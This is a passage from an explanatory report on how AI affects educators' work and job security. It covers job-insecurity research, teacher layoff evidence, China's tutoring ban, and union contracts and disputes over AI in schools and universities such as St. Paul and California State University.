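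The dispute was still unresolved in August 2026. The Universities of Wisconsin's *Policy Action Summary* (2026) of August 7 listed the policy among those in the final stages of revision. The system's official list still dated its last revision to November 24, 1997, so the old rule remained in force. The protest had delayed the new policy and improved the draft, but had not yet won professors lasting protection.

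### Graduate assistants

Universities were dividing up teaching and giving marking and seminars to graduate assistants long before AI. AI tools that give feedback and answer questions compete with the assistants for that work. Georgia Tech, for example, uses an AI teaching assistant called Jill Watson in large online classes.

In March 2024, graduate workers at Boston University went on strike over pay and benefits. Stan Sclaroff, the dean of arts and sciences, emailed professors ideas for keeping their courses going, including using generative AI to give feedback on assignments or lead "discussion" of the readings. After criticism, the university said it didn't believe AI could replace its graduate assistants. The strike lasted until October.

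The email shows how AI can weaken a strike, though it was only a suggestion and doesn't show that any assistant lost work to AI. Assistants have bargaining power because marking and discussion groups stop when they strike. Software that does this work tolerably for a few weeks can reduce that power, even if it isn't good enough to replace them permanently.

When there is no strike, software that takes over some marking gives teaching assistants more time for research, as long as the university keeps paying their full stipends. If the university offers fewer assistantships instead, some students may not be able to afford a doctorate, and fewer future lecturers will get practice in teaching.

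### When the gains don't cost anyone work

AI-made courses can reach people universities didn't teach before. Harvard says its bootcamp is partly for founders who may never study there. Ebner and Schön helped produce free online courses with avatars in English, Spanish, Portuguese and other languages. The avatars were so convincing that colleagues asked how the lecturers had learned such fluent Spanish.

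Neither project seems to have taken hours from the lecturers involved. Harvard kept live sessions, and few universities would have paid someone to give the same online course in several languages. Translators and film crews may have lost some work, and lecturers elsewhere could lose work if students chose these courses over local ones. ThePrint's *Harvard built AI clones of its faculty* notes that founders can practise pitches and get feedback without speaking to the real professors. Some founders might otherwise have paid a business coach.

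Whether staff benefit when software takes over repetitive work depends on how the university pays them. In the earlier example, each lecturer receives a fixed fee of $4,093 and spends 50 hours marking. If software did the marking and she checked a quarter of it, she would save 37.5 hours, and her pay would rise from about $22.70 to $28.70 an hour. A marker paid $15 an hour for the same work would lose $562.50. The lecturer keeps her gain only until the university enlarges her class or lowers the fee.

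AI tools can also create work that universities don't pay for. Somebody has to collect the materials for an avatar, test its answers and update it when the course changes. Ebner and Schön ask whether this work should count towards a lecturer's teaching load. If it doesn't, lecturers could end up working longer hours even if the avatar saves the university money.

Prestigious universities have a financial reason to be careful with AI-assisted courses. Ginsburg points out that making one widely available for credit could hurt a university whose degrees are valuable because they are scarce. Harvard's bootcamp avoids this problem by giving no credit. Universities that are losing students and money have less prestige to protect and more need to save, so their lecturers are probably at greater risk. In the two years to the end of 2024, Wisconsin moved six of its branch campuses entirely online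 to cut costs.

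## What insecurity and job loss do to educators and their students

A university's announcement of a trial of AI-made courses may worry a whole department, including the lecturers who will get another contract. Many more educators are likely to fear losing work to AI than to actually lose it, so the effects of fear on people who keep their jobs matter too.

### What job insecurity does to people

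Psychologists have studied job insecurity in many occupations since the 1980s. *No security* (Sverke, Hellgren and Näswall, 2002) pooled 72 studies with about 38,500 participants. Employees who felt their jobs were insecure were less satisfied with their work, less committed to their employer and in worse health. Job insecurity was less strongly linked to behaviour, especially among people in non-manual jobs. Teaching is a non-manual job, so a teacher who fears losing her post may feel much worse but work in much the same way.

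*Moving on Up Now* (Låstad, Pienaar and colleagues, 2025), a review of 237 studies of job insecurity and careers, found that people who felt insecure in their jobs were more likely to want to leave their employer or occupation and to look for other jobs. They also hid more knowledge from colleagues and did less to learn new skills. This behavior is bad for schools, where teachers borrow each other's lesson plans, and worse for schools that want their staff to learn to use AI.

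These links were generally weaker in longitudinal studies, where the same people answer questions more than once, than in cross-sectional studies, where they answer only once. A cross-sectional study can't show whether insecurity makes people unhappy or unhappy people feel insecure, and someone having a bad week may give gloomier answers to every question.

In *Short- and long-term health effects of job insecurity*, Mikucka, Arránz Becker and Wolf (2025) followed 12,624 people in Germany for at least nine years each. They compared each person's health in years of worry about job security with their health in other years, so a naturally gloomy temperament can't explain the result. On a scale from 0 to 100, mental health was 1.9 points lower and physical health 1.6 points lower in years of worry. Unemployment lowered mental health by 4.6 points and physical health by 3.2.

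The 1.9-point drop in mental health is small, but people didn't fully recover when the worry ended. One year of worry left a lasting loss equal to about 20 percent of the initial drop, and four years left 68 percent. A lecturer whose contract comes up for renewal every summer may therefore suffer more lasting harm than a professor who goes through one bad budget year. Poor mental health could also cause some of the worry, because people who fall ill have reason to fear for their jobs.

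Insecurity does less harm to people who could easily find another job, according to IZA World of Labor's *Health effects of job insecurity*. A physics teacher in a country short of physics teachers has less to fear than a part-time history lecturer, even if the same software could replace both.

### Layoff notices in Los Angeles and Washington State

The best evidence on how insecurity affects teaching comes from the recession that began in 2008, when American school districts laid off at least 170,000 teachers. Districts usually warn more teachers than they dismiss, because they have to send layoff notices before they know their budgets. California districts must send the notices by March 15 and confirm or withdraw each one by May 15. They can then rehire some laid-off teachers over the summer.

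*Are There Hidden Costs Associated with Conducting Layoffs* (Strunk, Goldhaber and colleagues, 2018) covers layoff notices from 2008–09 to 2011–12. Los Angeles warned 14,142 teachers and laid off 4,445, about three warnings per layoff. Washington State's districts warned 3,538 and laid off 561, more than six per layoff.

Strunk and colleagues measured each teacher's work by "value added". They predicted every pupil's test score from earlier scores and background, then averaged the difference between the actual and predicted scores across the teacher's pupils. In simplified form, they then broke this result down as follows:

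value added in one year = the teacher's usual level + effect of the notice or layoff + effects of experience, school and year + chance

Suppose a teacher's pupils usually score 0.10 standard deviations above the prediction, but only 0.04 above it in the year after she loses her job and gets it back. If similar teachers who received no notice show no drop, the 0.06 difference is the estimated effect of the layoff. Simply comparing teachers with and without notices would mislead, because districts send most notices to their newest teachers, who tend to be less effective anyway.

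| Teachers | Change in value added | When |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, laid off and rehired | −0.06 | The following year |
| Los Angeles, laid off and rehired | −0.03 to −0.04 | Two years later |
| Los Angeles, notice withdrawn | No clear change | Same year or later |
| Washington, notice withdrawn | −0.05 | Same year |

The Washington teachers whose layoff notices were withdrawn are the closest match to a teacher who fears AI but keeps her job. A drop of 0.05 or 0.06 would put an average pupil behind about two more classmates in every hundred. Strunk and colleagues compare the Los Angeles drop to having a first-year teacher instead of one with three or four years' experience. The loss is modest for each pupil, but it affects everyone in the class.

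In Los Angeles, layoff notices that were later withdrawn could hardly have affected the same year's scores, because they arrived when pupils were already taking their tests. Washington's districts often warned teachers earlier, some in January. Los Angeles scores showed no clear drop in later years, which suggests that teaching recovers once the threat has passed.

The Los Angeles result for rehired teachers is fairly convincing. Their value added had not been falling before the layoff, and moving to a new school or grade didn't explain the drop. Strunk and colleagues suspect that the teachers became less committed or spent their time looking for other work. Rehired teachers also got lower-achieving classes. The result held after the researchers adjusted for this, but those classes may have been harder to teach in ways that test scores don't show.

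The Washington result is less certain than the Los Angeles one, because only 279 teachers in the grades studied had a notice withdrawn. The researchers calculate that it would no longer be statistically significant if bias accounted for a third of the drop, compared with 61 percent for Los Angeles.

Fear of AI is usually vaguer than a dated layoff notice. It may do less harm in any one month, but it has no set end date like May 15. A school's announcement could make it more like a layoff notice. If the school of 600 pupils in the earlier example announced that it would cut a third of its teaching posts without saying which ones, it would threaten three teachers for each post it cut, much as Los Angeles did.

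Layoffs themselves also harm students. Kraft and Bleiberg (2021), in *The Inequitable Effects of Teacher Layoffs*, reviewed research on the same recession and found that layoffs lowered achievement and affected schools, teachers and students unevenly. Rules that protect senior staff concentrated job losses among teachers of colour, who were more likely to be early in their careers. If districts used the same rules for AI-related cuts, the job losses would probably fall on many of the same groups.

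### What educators say about AI

In autumn 2025, California State University invited all its students and employees to answer a survey about AI. Its report, *Ahead of the Curve* (2026), gives the results from 94,060 people, including 6,085 faculty. Of the faculty respondents, 78 percent were concerned about AI's effect on job security.

The question seems to have measured worry about AI and work in general rather than how many people expected to lose their own jobs, since students were even more concerned (82 percent, compared with 78 percent) and most of them haven't started their careers. Participation was voluntary, and roughly 21 percent of the university's faculty and other staff, who number about 63,000, replied.

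Faculty disagreed about how AI had affected their work so far. In answer to separate questions, 56 percent reported a positive effect on their teaching and research, and 52 percent reported a negative one. The university calls faculty the only group in which a majority report both, but from these percentages it is certain only that at least 8 percent did. Many of the others may have seen only benefits or only harm.

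The figures from the AAUP's smaller survey of December 2024 also require caution. Its report gives the 76 and 40 percent mentioned earlier for AI's harm to job enthusiasm and academic freedom, but elsewhere the AAUP gives 38 and 20 percent without explaining the difference. Even the lower figures show a substantial loss. Part-time faculty agreed almost unanimously that job security and wages need to improve as AI spreads, which is unsurprising given their contracts.

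Educators outside the United States seem less worried about losing their jobs. Georgiou (2026), in *AI and the future of teachers*, asked 300 people, mainly in Cyprus, how much AI would contribute to the loss of teaching jobs over the next ten years. Their expectations were low to moderate, and higher among those who already saw automated feedback, large AI platforms and standardized lessons. Only 130 were schoolteachers or university teachers, and the rest included school leaders and AI developers. Georgiou also cites a survey of 453 Ukrainian university teachers, who didn't expect AI to replace many of them within five years and were more afraid of losing control over it.

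Interviews give a better idea of what teachers think they could lose. For *Relief or displacement*, Dangol, Bowers and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 teachers in a large American school district that had been encouraging them to use AI since 2023. One said AI had cut her stress "like 80 fold" because it gave her ideas when she was exhausted. Another asked, "If AI's doing all this work, then what am I doing?"

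Dangol and colleagues use "displacement" mostly to mean the loss of a teacher's judgement and relationships with students, not the loss of a job. The district's head of educational technology sent the invitations, so the sample may favour teachers already interested in AI. Even so, the teachers' worries fit the pre-ChatGPT survey of Swedish academics, who were more afraid of their jobs getting worse than of losing them.

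### Does fear of AI make teachers quit?

Just under a fifth of American teachers planned to leave their jobs at the end of the 2025–26 school year, about the same share as a year earlier. *Why Teachers Say They Leave the Profession* (Peetz Stephens and Whiteleather, 2026) reports that teachers blamed student behaviour, pay and poor work-life balance. If fear of AI were driving many of them out, the share would probably have risen as AI spread through schools.

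These figures come from the research organisation RAND, which doesn't track whether teachers carry out their plans. According to Sparks, earlier research shows that teachers who plan to quit are more likely than others to do so, but the uncertain economy may now be keeping some of them in their jobs. Teachers' earnings make up 60 percent of their families' income on average. Insecurity can therefore make teachers both want to leave and fear leaving, so stable staffing doesn't show that they feel secure.

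Li and Gao (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) adoption and Chinese art teachers’ career exploration behavior*, surveyed 381 art teachers in China and found that those who used AI more also did more to explore other career options. Job insecurity and the belief that AI could replace their work partly explained this link.

Teachers who use AI may be exploring new careers because it frightens them into leaving, but there are other possible explanations. Ambition might lead a teacher both to try AI and to look into new careers, and a teacher who already wants to leave might learn AI to improve her chances. Exploring careers could also mean learning digital art in order to stay. The link between AI use and career exploration was stronger where teachers' institutions were better prepared for AI, which fits ambition at least as well as fear. Li and Gao questioned the teachers only once and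 state that their data can't establish cause.

Teachers may fear having too little time to learn new tools as much as they fear AI itself. In *The study of Chinese EFL teachers' emotions in the digital transformation*, the fear about time scored 3.97 among teachers of English as a foreign language, slightly above the 3.87 for the threat from AI. A school could reduce the fear about time by giving teachers a few free hours, whatever happens to their jobs later.

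Better evidence would come from asking the same teachers about AI every year and then recording who left. Comparing similar schools before and after some of them announced plans to replace teachers with AI would be better still.

### The work of those who stay

*AI Security Literacy* (2026) reports on a national survey of up to 1,987 public-school teachers by RAND and Gallup in autumn 2025. In the survey, 72.5 percent expected their own use of AI to make teaching easier, but 61.9 percent expected students' use to make it harder. Whether a teacher's workload rises or falls depends partly on which effect is larger, and her employer has only partial control over that.

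Martha Lincoln, an anthropologist at San Francisco State University, has had to redesign many of her assignments so that students can't simply hand them to a chatbot. She also searches their essays for signs of AI, which she called a "very frustrating and wasteful way to spend time" in the Los Angeles Times article *A $17-million bet brought ChatGPT to CSU campuses* (2026). She opposes the university's contract with OpenAI. In the AAUP survey, 91 percent of respondents were also at least somewhat concerned about preventing academic dishonesty.

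AI's mistakes create more work for teachers. Dangol and colleagues interviewed a social studies teacher who used AI to write test questions but found that it mostly couldn't read graphs. The teacher had to describe each graph in words and then heavily edit the resulting question. Another teacher kept rewriting her prompts until she gave up. A literacy teacher checks almost every fact before posting anything.

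Teachers still report that AI saves them time. One interviewee described teaching as an 80-hour-a-week job and used AI as an assistant for paperwork. An essay in Education Week links confidence in using AI with less workload strain and anxiety, but says only that AI "may help". Most of this evidence is self-reported, and few people can accurately estimate how long a task would have taken without AI.

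Teachers can lose the time AI saves them if their employer enlarges classes. Suppose a teacher has five classes of 25 and takes ten minutes to mark each essay, or nearly 21 hours for one assignment. If classes grow to 30, she has 150 essays to mark. If AI cuts the time to five minutes per essay, she needs 12.5 hours and still saves time. But if she has to correct so many of the AI's comments that each essay takes eight and a half minutes, she needs just over 21 hours and saves nothing. With classes of 30, she spends less time marking than before only if AI cuts the time per essay by more than a sixth. She also has 25 more students to get to know, and the software doesn't make that faster.

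Many educators can't choose their tools. In the AAUP survey, 15 percent of respondents said their institution required them to use AI, and nearly 81 percent had to use other educational technology, such as the course platform Canvas. The AAUP notes that some of these products include AI-like data analysis, so some people may be using AI at work without realising it. Seventy-one percent of respondents said administrators led most decisions about AI.

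Teachers are also wary of software that watches them teach. *ClassMind* (2025), a paper on AI for observing lessons, reports a survey in which 72 percent of teachers were comfortable with AI commenting on their lesson plans, but 52 percent were uncomfortable with it analysing how they interact with students. Such feedback could help a new teacher whom colleagues rarely observe. But it makes teachers feel less secure if the school also uses it to decide whose contract to renew.

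The loss of judgement is harder to measure, and teachers sometimes cause it themselves. One teacher in Dangol and colleagues' study planned to have an avatar give lessons during absences, so that the substitute could "just push the play button". The teacher would keep control of the lesson, but the substitute would be left only supervising a video. Zach Justus, who runs faculty development at California State University's Chico campus, tells lecturers, "Don't outsource the thing that you love." That advice is sensible for a tenured professor, but a lecturer whose department hands her ready-made AI materials may not get to choose which parts of the job to keep.

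### What happens to teachers who lose their jobs

Many laid-off teachers don't return to teaching quickly. About half of the teachers Los Angeles laid off during the recession were not teaching in the district a year later. Strunk and colleagues couldn't see whether these teachers had found work in other Californian districts, so more of them may have stayed in the profession than the figure suggests. In Washington, 63 percent of laid-off teachers had no public teaching job in the state the following year.

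Research on layoffs in other occupations suggests that teachers who lose their jobs may face lower pay as well. Strunk and colleagues cite studies in which laid-off workers earned less over their lifetimes, and the losses were largest for experienced workers and during recessions. Part of the reason is that some of what people know is useful only to their old employer. A teacher who moves to another school can still use her knowledge of algebra but may lose her place on the salary scale, and if she takes an office job, her teaching licence may be of little use.

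Those studies don't show how much former teachers lose. A mathematics teacher who moves into software might earn more. A part-time lecturer loses little pay when one course is cut, but she may have depended on several. A teacher who loses her job during a teacher shortage can apply elsewhere, while one who loses it because every nearby college has bought the same software will find fewer openings.

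### China's tutoring ban

China's ban on for-profit tutoring is an extreme example of job openings disappearing all at once. In July 2021 the government banned companies from tutoring school subjects for profit, to ease the pressure on students and reduce inequality. Companies had to become non-profits or leave the market.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Biting the hand that teaches*, used online job advertisements and company registrations to measure what followed the ban. Within four months, tutoring companies' job advertisements fell by 89 percent. Half as many new companies opened, and three times as many closed. Because the ban applied everywhere, they compared cities with many school-age children, which had larger tutoring markets, with cities that had fewer. For every 10,000 additional children, a city lost about 50 more education job openings a month.

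Huang and colleagues estimate in *The Economic Toll of China's Tutoring Ban* (2025) that the ban eliminated 3 million job openings in four months, a calculation they call "back-of-the-envelope". The number of people who lost work could be higher or lower, because a company can stop advertising jobs without dismissing staff, and one that closes dismisses staff whose jobs it wasn't advertising.

Tutors couldn't easily switch to subjects that the ban didn't cover. Arts and sports training also shrank, even though the government wanted more of it, partly because the same owners often ran both kinds of business. Including arts and sports companies roughly doubled the estimated damage. Job advertisements remained low through 2022.

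The ban, not AI, caused this collapse, so the numbers don't forecast AI's effects. The ban closed companies whose customers still wanted tutoring, whereas AI takes away customers, as it did at Chegg. A government can also impose a ban in a day, while families usually change their habits more slowly, so tutors who lose customers to AI have more time to look for other work.

The ban in China shows how hard it is to find similar work when many employers shrink at once. A tutor who loses a job in a healthy market can apply to a competitor, but after the ban most competitors had stopped hiring too. The same could happen with AI if it drew customers away from a whole type of tutoring. The ban also suggests that tutors in subjects AI teaches badly could still lose their jobs if their employer depends on income from subjects AI teaches well.

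### Severance, redeployment and retraining

Huang and colleagues conclude that a policy like China's needs "credible transition support" for workers. For educators who lose work to AI, that could mean severance pay, another post with the same employer or training for a different job. Contingent lecturers often get none of these when their contracts expire, because the university hasn't formally dismissed them.

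Rehiring helped many teachers during the recession. Los Angeles offered jobs back by seniority within each subject area as its finances became clearer, and most of those who received an offer accepted. But the district had cut those jobs only because it was short of money, and it still needed teachers for the lessons. If software has taken over the lessons, a better budget may not restore the job.

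Large employers can also reassign staff. Houston's school district finds places at other schools for some teachers who can't stay at its AI-themed ones. Reassignment is much harder for a small college with one history department, or for any district that is losing pupils and closing schools.

A school that replaces teachers with software could offer them the new supervisory jobs as guides. In the 600-pupil school, there would be enough of these jobs for only half of the displaced teachers if pupils were in groups of 50, and enough for all of them if the groups were of 25. In both cases, the guides would earn little more than half their old pay.

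Most AI training offered to educators prepares them to use AI in their current jobs. The American Federation of Teachers, one of the largest US teachers' unions, announced a $23 million partnership with AI companies to train about 400,000 educators, according to Dangol and colleagues. That comes to about $57.50 per person, enough for a short course but far too little to prepare someone for a new occupation. At California State University, roughly seven in ten faculty respondents wanted formal AI training.

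Such training may make a teacher more useful to her school and more attractive to another one. It does less for a lecturer who is no longer needed to teach her course, because she needs a job opening elsewhere more than skill at writing prompts. Låstad and colleagues found that people who feel insecure about their jobs do less to develop their skills, so if a college offers training only after announcing cuts, the staff who most need it may be the least likely to take it up.

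## Union contracts and labour disputes over AI teaching

While severance and retraining help educators after they lose work, unions try to prevent the loss by negotiating limits on how employers can use AI. But an employer may not have to negotiate if the law treats AI as an ordinary purchase.

### A purchase or a change in working conditions

State laws set the bargaining rights of most American teachers at public schools and universities. Where those laws allow bargaining, the employer must negotiate with the union over pay, hours and working conditions. Its management rights let it decide other matters alone, such as which courses to offer or which laptops to buy.

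Employers can make some decisions alone but have to negotiate over the effects on staff. Suppose a college wants to use software to mark essays. If the decision itself is negotiable, the college has to bargain in good faith before it starts. If only the effects are negotiable, it can go ahead with the software but has to negotiate over, say, severance pay for the markers. The union has no veto in either case, because the employer has to bargain but doesn't have to agree. In many states, the employer can impose its last offer once talks and any required mediation have failed.

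Employers tend to prefer a duty to negotiate only over the effects of AI, not the decision to use it. In *Memorandum of Understanding Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a July proposal to its faculty union, California State University claims the right to "introduce, pilot, modify, or discontinue" AI systems. It offers to negotiate only over the "identifiable, foreseeable impacts" on matters that state law makes negotiable.

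Rob Weil of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) rejects comparing AI to laptops, which he calls "your mother's technology". In the AFT's *Bargaining for the future*, he argues that AI touches every part of an educator's work, so a union can demand bargaining whenever AI affects how people teach. That may be too broad, since a new textbook also affects how people teach, and districts often choose textbooks without bargaining. Employers can also object that the average American district has access to about 3,000 digital tools and could hardly negotiate over each one.

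Unions have a stronger argument when software takes over work that their members do. If a college paid an outside company to mark student essays that its lecturers had been marking, the union would probably demand to negotiate, and it can argue that giving the same essays to software is no different.

Many educators have no legal right to bargain collectively over AI teaching. Texas and North Carolina prohibit collective bargaining for public-school teachers, so teachers in Houston have no union contract that could limit the Alpha pilot there. At private universities, many professors count as managers under a 1980 Supreme Court decision, *NLRB v. Yeshiva University*, and therefore lack that right.

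### What St. Paul's teachers won

In St. Paul, Minnesota, the school district's human resources director told the teachers' union that she couldn't promise AI would not lead to job cuts. Leah VanDassor, president of the Saint Paul Federation of Educators, decided that the contract had to address AI. The union became one of the first in the country to win explicit AI terms in a school contract.

Its members already had a complaint about AI. The district had adopted a phonics programme that requires teachers to enter pupils' spelling-test results into an AI tool, which groups the pupils by their errors and suggests lessons. One teacher told VanDassor, "Well, that's my job." Nobody had lost a post, but the tool had taken over a judgement that teachers valued.

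The union first proposed that AI could not be a reason for the district to "eliminate or reduce the positions, hours or compensation" of union members. The final contract only prevents the district from cutting their jobs as an "immediate and foreseeable result" of adopting AI.

The change removed several protections. A cut in hours or pay doesn't eliminate anyone, so the final wording probably allows it. The word "immediate" also gives the district an argument if it delays layoffs. If it adopts an AI tutor this year and lays off teachers in two years, when money is short, the union would have to show that the layoffs were an immediate result of adopting the tutor.

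The largest gap is attrition, because the contract protects people and not posts. If the same share of staff leaves each year and the district replaces none of them, the number of posts left is:

posts left = original posts × (1 − share leaving each year)^years

If a district with 1,000 posts lost 8 percent of its staff each year, a rate chosen for illustration, and did not replace them, it would have 659 posts after five years. It would have cut just over a third of its posts without dismissing anyone.

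| Years | Posts left if nobody is replaced | Posts left if half are replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 920 | 960 |
| 3 | 779 | 885 |
| 5 | 659 | 815 |

The last column is more realistic, because no district could leave every vacancy open. It would still need people for young children, disabled pupils and subjects the software doesn't cover. But even the district in that column would lose 185 posts in five years.

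The union's original wording would have covered unfilled vacancies, since it protected "positions". The union would still have had to show that the district left them open because of AI, which would have been hard while enrolment was falling. VanDassor, who knows about the gap, called the result "not great" but "a start", and plans to build on it in the next contract.

St. Paul's teachers did better on how the district uses AI. The contract gives them a direct part in choosing, buying, introducing and assessing new tools. It also bars the district from disciplining teachers, transferring them against their will or declining to renew their contracts based solely on data from AI. Because of the word "solely", a principal can still act on an AI score after reviewing it and agreeing with it. But a teacher can question the principal's reasons at a hearing, which she can't do with a score.

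### The bots at Sacramento State

A dispute over three chatbots began at California State University's Sacramento campus. In February 2025 the faculty union, the California Faculty Association, complained to the state's Public Employment Relations Board, which handles disputes between public employers and unions. The union represents about 29,000 professors, lecturers, counsellors, librarians and coaches across the university system.

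The California Faculty Association's *Unfair Practice Charge* (2025) accuses Alexander "Sasha" Sidorkin, then the campus's chief AI officer, of creating all three:

- A mental health bot for students, with a link on a campus web page and the words "AI is better than nothing, when a counselor isn't available."
- A bot that interpreted the faculty contract, and gave wrong answers about members' rights when union staff tested it.
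- Tutoring bots that would use professors' own syllabuses and course materials to give students feedback.

The union argued that counselling students and advising them on their progress were its members' work, so the university had to negotiate before giving that work to other people or machines. It asked the board to stop the bots and to make the university negotiate before developing others.

The university denied the charges, telling the board that Sidorkin had developed no such bots and that no AI had done any counselling, according to a CalMatters article republished by Local News Matters. Sidorkin also denied creating a counselling bot. He said he had only suggested telling students, in a course syllabus, that they could use ChatGPT if no counsellor was available, and he still thinks they should be told.

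The evidence for the tutoring bots is much better than for the counselling bot, because the union attached an email from Sidorkin. In January 2025 he invited professors to send in their materials, and about 18 did so on the first day. A day or so after the invitation, he wrote that campus leaders had told him to retract it and shut down the bots that people had begun testing. He added that he still thought such bots could improve students' results and reduce professors' workload. The union found that message disturbing because the university was issuing layoff notices at the time.

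None of this shows that anyone lost a job to a bot. The tutoring bots lasted only a few days, and professors had volunteered for them. Sidorkin, himself a union member, told CalMatters that the charges made the union "look like they're Luddites". Dozens of Sacramento professors have since built chatbots for their own courses with ChatGPT accounts the university provides. The university later eliminated Sidorkin's post as AI officer in a round of layoffs, and he went on teaching there as a professor of education.

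The two sides settled in March 2026, and the union withdrew its complaint. According to Local News Matters, the campus agreed to negotiate before it introduces any bot or similar program whose "primary purpose" is to do union members' work or to evaluate faculty. The California Faculty Association's *Protecting our Jobs from AI!* adds that the campus must notify the union of AI that affects its members' work, and had until the end of May to list all its existing uses of AI.

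The settlement gives the union warning and a chance to negotiate, but it doesn't prohibit any bot. Much depends on the words "primary purpose". A program built to mark essays clearly qualifies, but a general chatbot that also marks essays may not, and the university mostly buys general chatbots. The settlement also does little about professors who hand over parts of their own work to AI.

Patrick Oberle, a Sacramento geographer and union member, fears that a campus might encourage professors to use AI for marking, then enlarge their classes and hire fewer people as others retire. CalMatters reported that this hadn't yet happened in any formal way.

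### ChatGPT and the contract talks in California

The union has a second case before the labour board, about the whole university system. In February 2025 the chancellor, Mildred García, announced an AI initiative that included ChatGPT for all students and staff. Few people on the campuses knew it was coming. Martha Lincoln and Martha Kenney of San Francisco State wrote in the AAUP's magazine that the university had not publicised the existence of its committee on generative AI, and that only two professors and one student had sat on it.

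According to the California Faculty Association's *Unfair Practice Charge on A.I. Initiative Filed Against CSU Admin*, the union demanded to negotiate and the university refused, saying the AI initiative didn't affect terms of employment. The union filed its charge on March 13, 2025. It was worried about cost-cutting and about the lectures and other materials its members store on university platforms.

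This case tests the legal question better than the one in Sacramento because ChatGPT isn't assigned to anybody's job. If the union wins, the university may have to negotiate over AI that only might change its members' work. If the union loses, the duty to bargain may begin only when software takes over an identifiable task, and by then the university may have signed a multi-year contract. The California Faculty Association's *CFA’s PERB Hearing on Management’s AI Initiative Now Underway* reported that the hearing had begun and would continue on July 23, 2026. An administrative law judge then writes a proposed decision, which either side can appeal.

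Meanwhile the union and the university have been negotiating a new contract since spring 2025. They agree on some of the AI terms. Both would allow only a human to be the instructor of record for a course, and both say that faculty may not use AI to replace "faculty-led instruction". The California Faculty Association's *Article X Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its proposal from June, shows where they differ:

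| Issue | Union's proposal | University's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Instructor of record | Must be human | Must be human |
| Other faculty work, such as counselling | University may not assign it to AI | No such limit |
| Evaluating and monitoring faculty | No AI | AI may assist but not decide on its own |
| Refusing to use AI | No discipline, with some exceptions | No discipline for refusal "by itself", with some exceptions |
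| Major new developments in AI | Both sides negotiate again | No such duty |
| Legal form | Permanent article of the contract | Memorandum that expires with the contract |

The memorandum's legal form may matter more than any single term. The university's text opens by calling its contents "general, aspirational principles" that are "not intended to create new rights or obligations". A few lines later, it requires a human instructor of record in much firmer language. If the university broke this requirement, its lawyers could cite the introduction to argue that the union had no right to enforce it. The university says the memorandum is temporary because AI is changing quickly. That is a fair reason to review the terms often, but it doesn't explain why they should create no rights.

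Even an enforceable rule about the instructor of record would protect few lecturers. In the earlier example of ten part-time lecturers whose sections became one large AI-assisted course, the university kept one as instructor of record, so it would have complied with the rule while cutting the work of the other nine.

Limits on class size would protect those nine better, because the union wouldn't have to prove why the university had merged their sections. A course with 250 students needs ten sections if none may have more than 25, whatever software the university buys. The union has asked for predictable enrolment caps and a quicker route to long-term appointments for lecturers. The university rejected its proposals on workload and job protection, according to the California Faculty Association's *Side-by-Side Breakdown of CFA Proposals vs Management Takebacks* (2026). The union wrote that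 comparison to win its members' support, so it presents the university's position unfavourably.

Both sides also propose a one-time $2.5 million fund for training, including AI training. The fund amounts to about $86 for each of the 29,000 people the union represents, and less than a fifth of what the university pays OpenAI each year.

The union declared an impasse on July 9, 2026. In November, 97 percent of those who voted authorised a strike, and in early December the union announced that an indefinite strike would begin on February 1, 2027 unless the two sides reached a deal, as Farzan (2026) reports in *Cal State faculty say strike begins February 1*. The university responded that a strike would disrupt students' education and that it preferred to keep negotiating. The union's last strike, in 2024, ended after a day.

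The law may delay the strike because a neutral fact-finder must first finish examining the dispute, with a last hearing on December 10. Wisconsin Bail Out the People Movement's *California Faculty Association (CFA) Members Vote YES to Authorize a Strike* (2026), a reprint of the union's announcement, says that the report will take several weeks and that a ten-day silent period follows.

AI is only one of the issues, and pay has caused much of the anger. The university has offered a one-time payment of 3 percent and then a 3 percent raise, while the union wants annual raises of 2 percentage points above inflation. The union could therefore accept weaker AI terms for more money, as unions often do with demands that protect future members more than current ones. A long strike would show whether the university tries to use the software it has bought to keep courses going, as a Boston University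 dean suggested doing in 2024.

### What other contracts protect

The AI toolkit that the AFT (2026) updated in February quotes clauses from six recent agreements in higher education. They protect different things:

| Agreement | Main requirement | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| City University of New York, 2023–27 | The instructor of record for every course holds an instructional staff title | Posts |
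| University of Michigan library, archive and museum staff, 2025–29 | Written consent before the employer copies an employee's voice or likeness | Likeness |
| Heartland Community College, 2025 | A committee reviews AI tools and can demand vendor contracts | Consultation |
| Oregon State University, 2024–29 | A joint committee discusses generative AI, normally once a year | Consultation |
| Miami University librarians, 2025 | A joint committee discusses concerns about AI | Consultation |
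| Brown University postdocs, 2025–29 | The university notifies the union of AI policies that affect working conditions and discusses them | Consultation |

Four of the six quoted clauses mainly guarantee a discussion. None of the six limits cuts in hours or regulates using AI to evaluate staff, though the AFT also offers its local unions model language on job security and workload.

The New York clause also applies to online courses, so the university can't run a course without an instructor. But like the rule proposed in California, it doesn't limit how many students one instructor can have.

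The Michigan clause would stop the university from making an avatar of a librarian without asking her. Because it refers to an "actual Employee", a former employee might have to argue that it still covers her. The same agreement lets staff use their professional judgement about when AI is appropriate in their work, which addresses the St. Paul teachers' complaint about the phonics tool.

Consultation clauses vary in strength. A yearly meeting at Oregon State could take place months after a purchase. Heartland's committee can see vendor contracts, a tool's intended uses and its likely effects on faculty roles. Staff who get that information early can object before the college spends the money. They also don't have to file a public records request, whereas the union president in Springfield did.

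### Bargaining in Europe

Consultation clauses don't fully solve the problem of AI features that companies add to software universities already use. Ponce Del Castillo (2026), in *Governing Artificial intelligence in the Higher Education Sector*, a volume from the European Trade Union Institute and the European Trade Union Committee for Education, notes that education platforms increasingly include AI assistants and automated flagging by default. Companies often add these features without consultation, which makes it harder for universities and unions to influence how staff use them.

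Any right to negotiate over new technology is weaker when AI arrives through updates to software a university already uses. A union can challenge a university's decision to buy an AI marking system, but if the company that runs the university's course platform adds automated marking in an update, the university may never formally decide anything. A union could negotiate over uses instead of purchases, for example by seeking a rule that no software may mark final essays, whoever supplied it.

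Some European employees have stronger rights than Americans do. German works councils, for instance, generally have to agree before an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff. Those rights cover surveillance better than staffing, so they would give a lecturer less protection against software that takes over her work.

Ponce Del Castillo and Martina di Ridolfo, in the opening chapter, also find little robust evidence that AI saves academics time. If a university wants to give each lecturer more students because AI has shortened the marking, a union could cite this finding in negotiations and ask the university to measure the saving first. They also find few studies comparing how universities in different European countries use AI, so unions have little research to help them learn from each other's agreements.

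### The AFT's academy and its agreement with Microsoft

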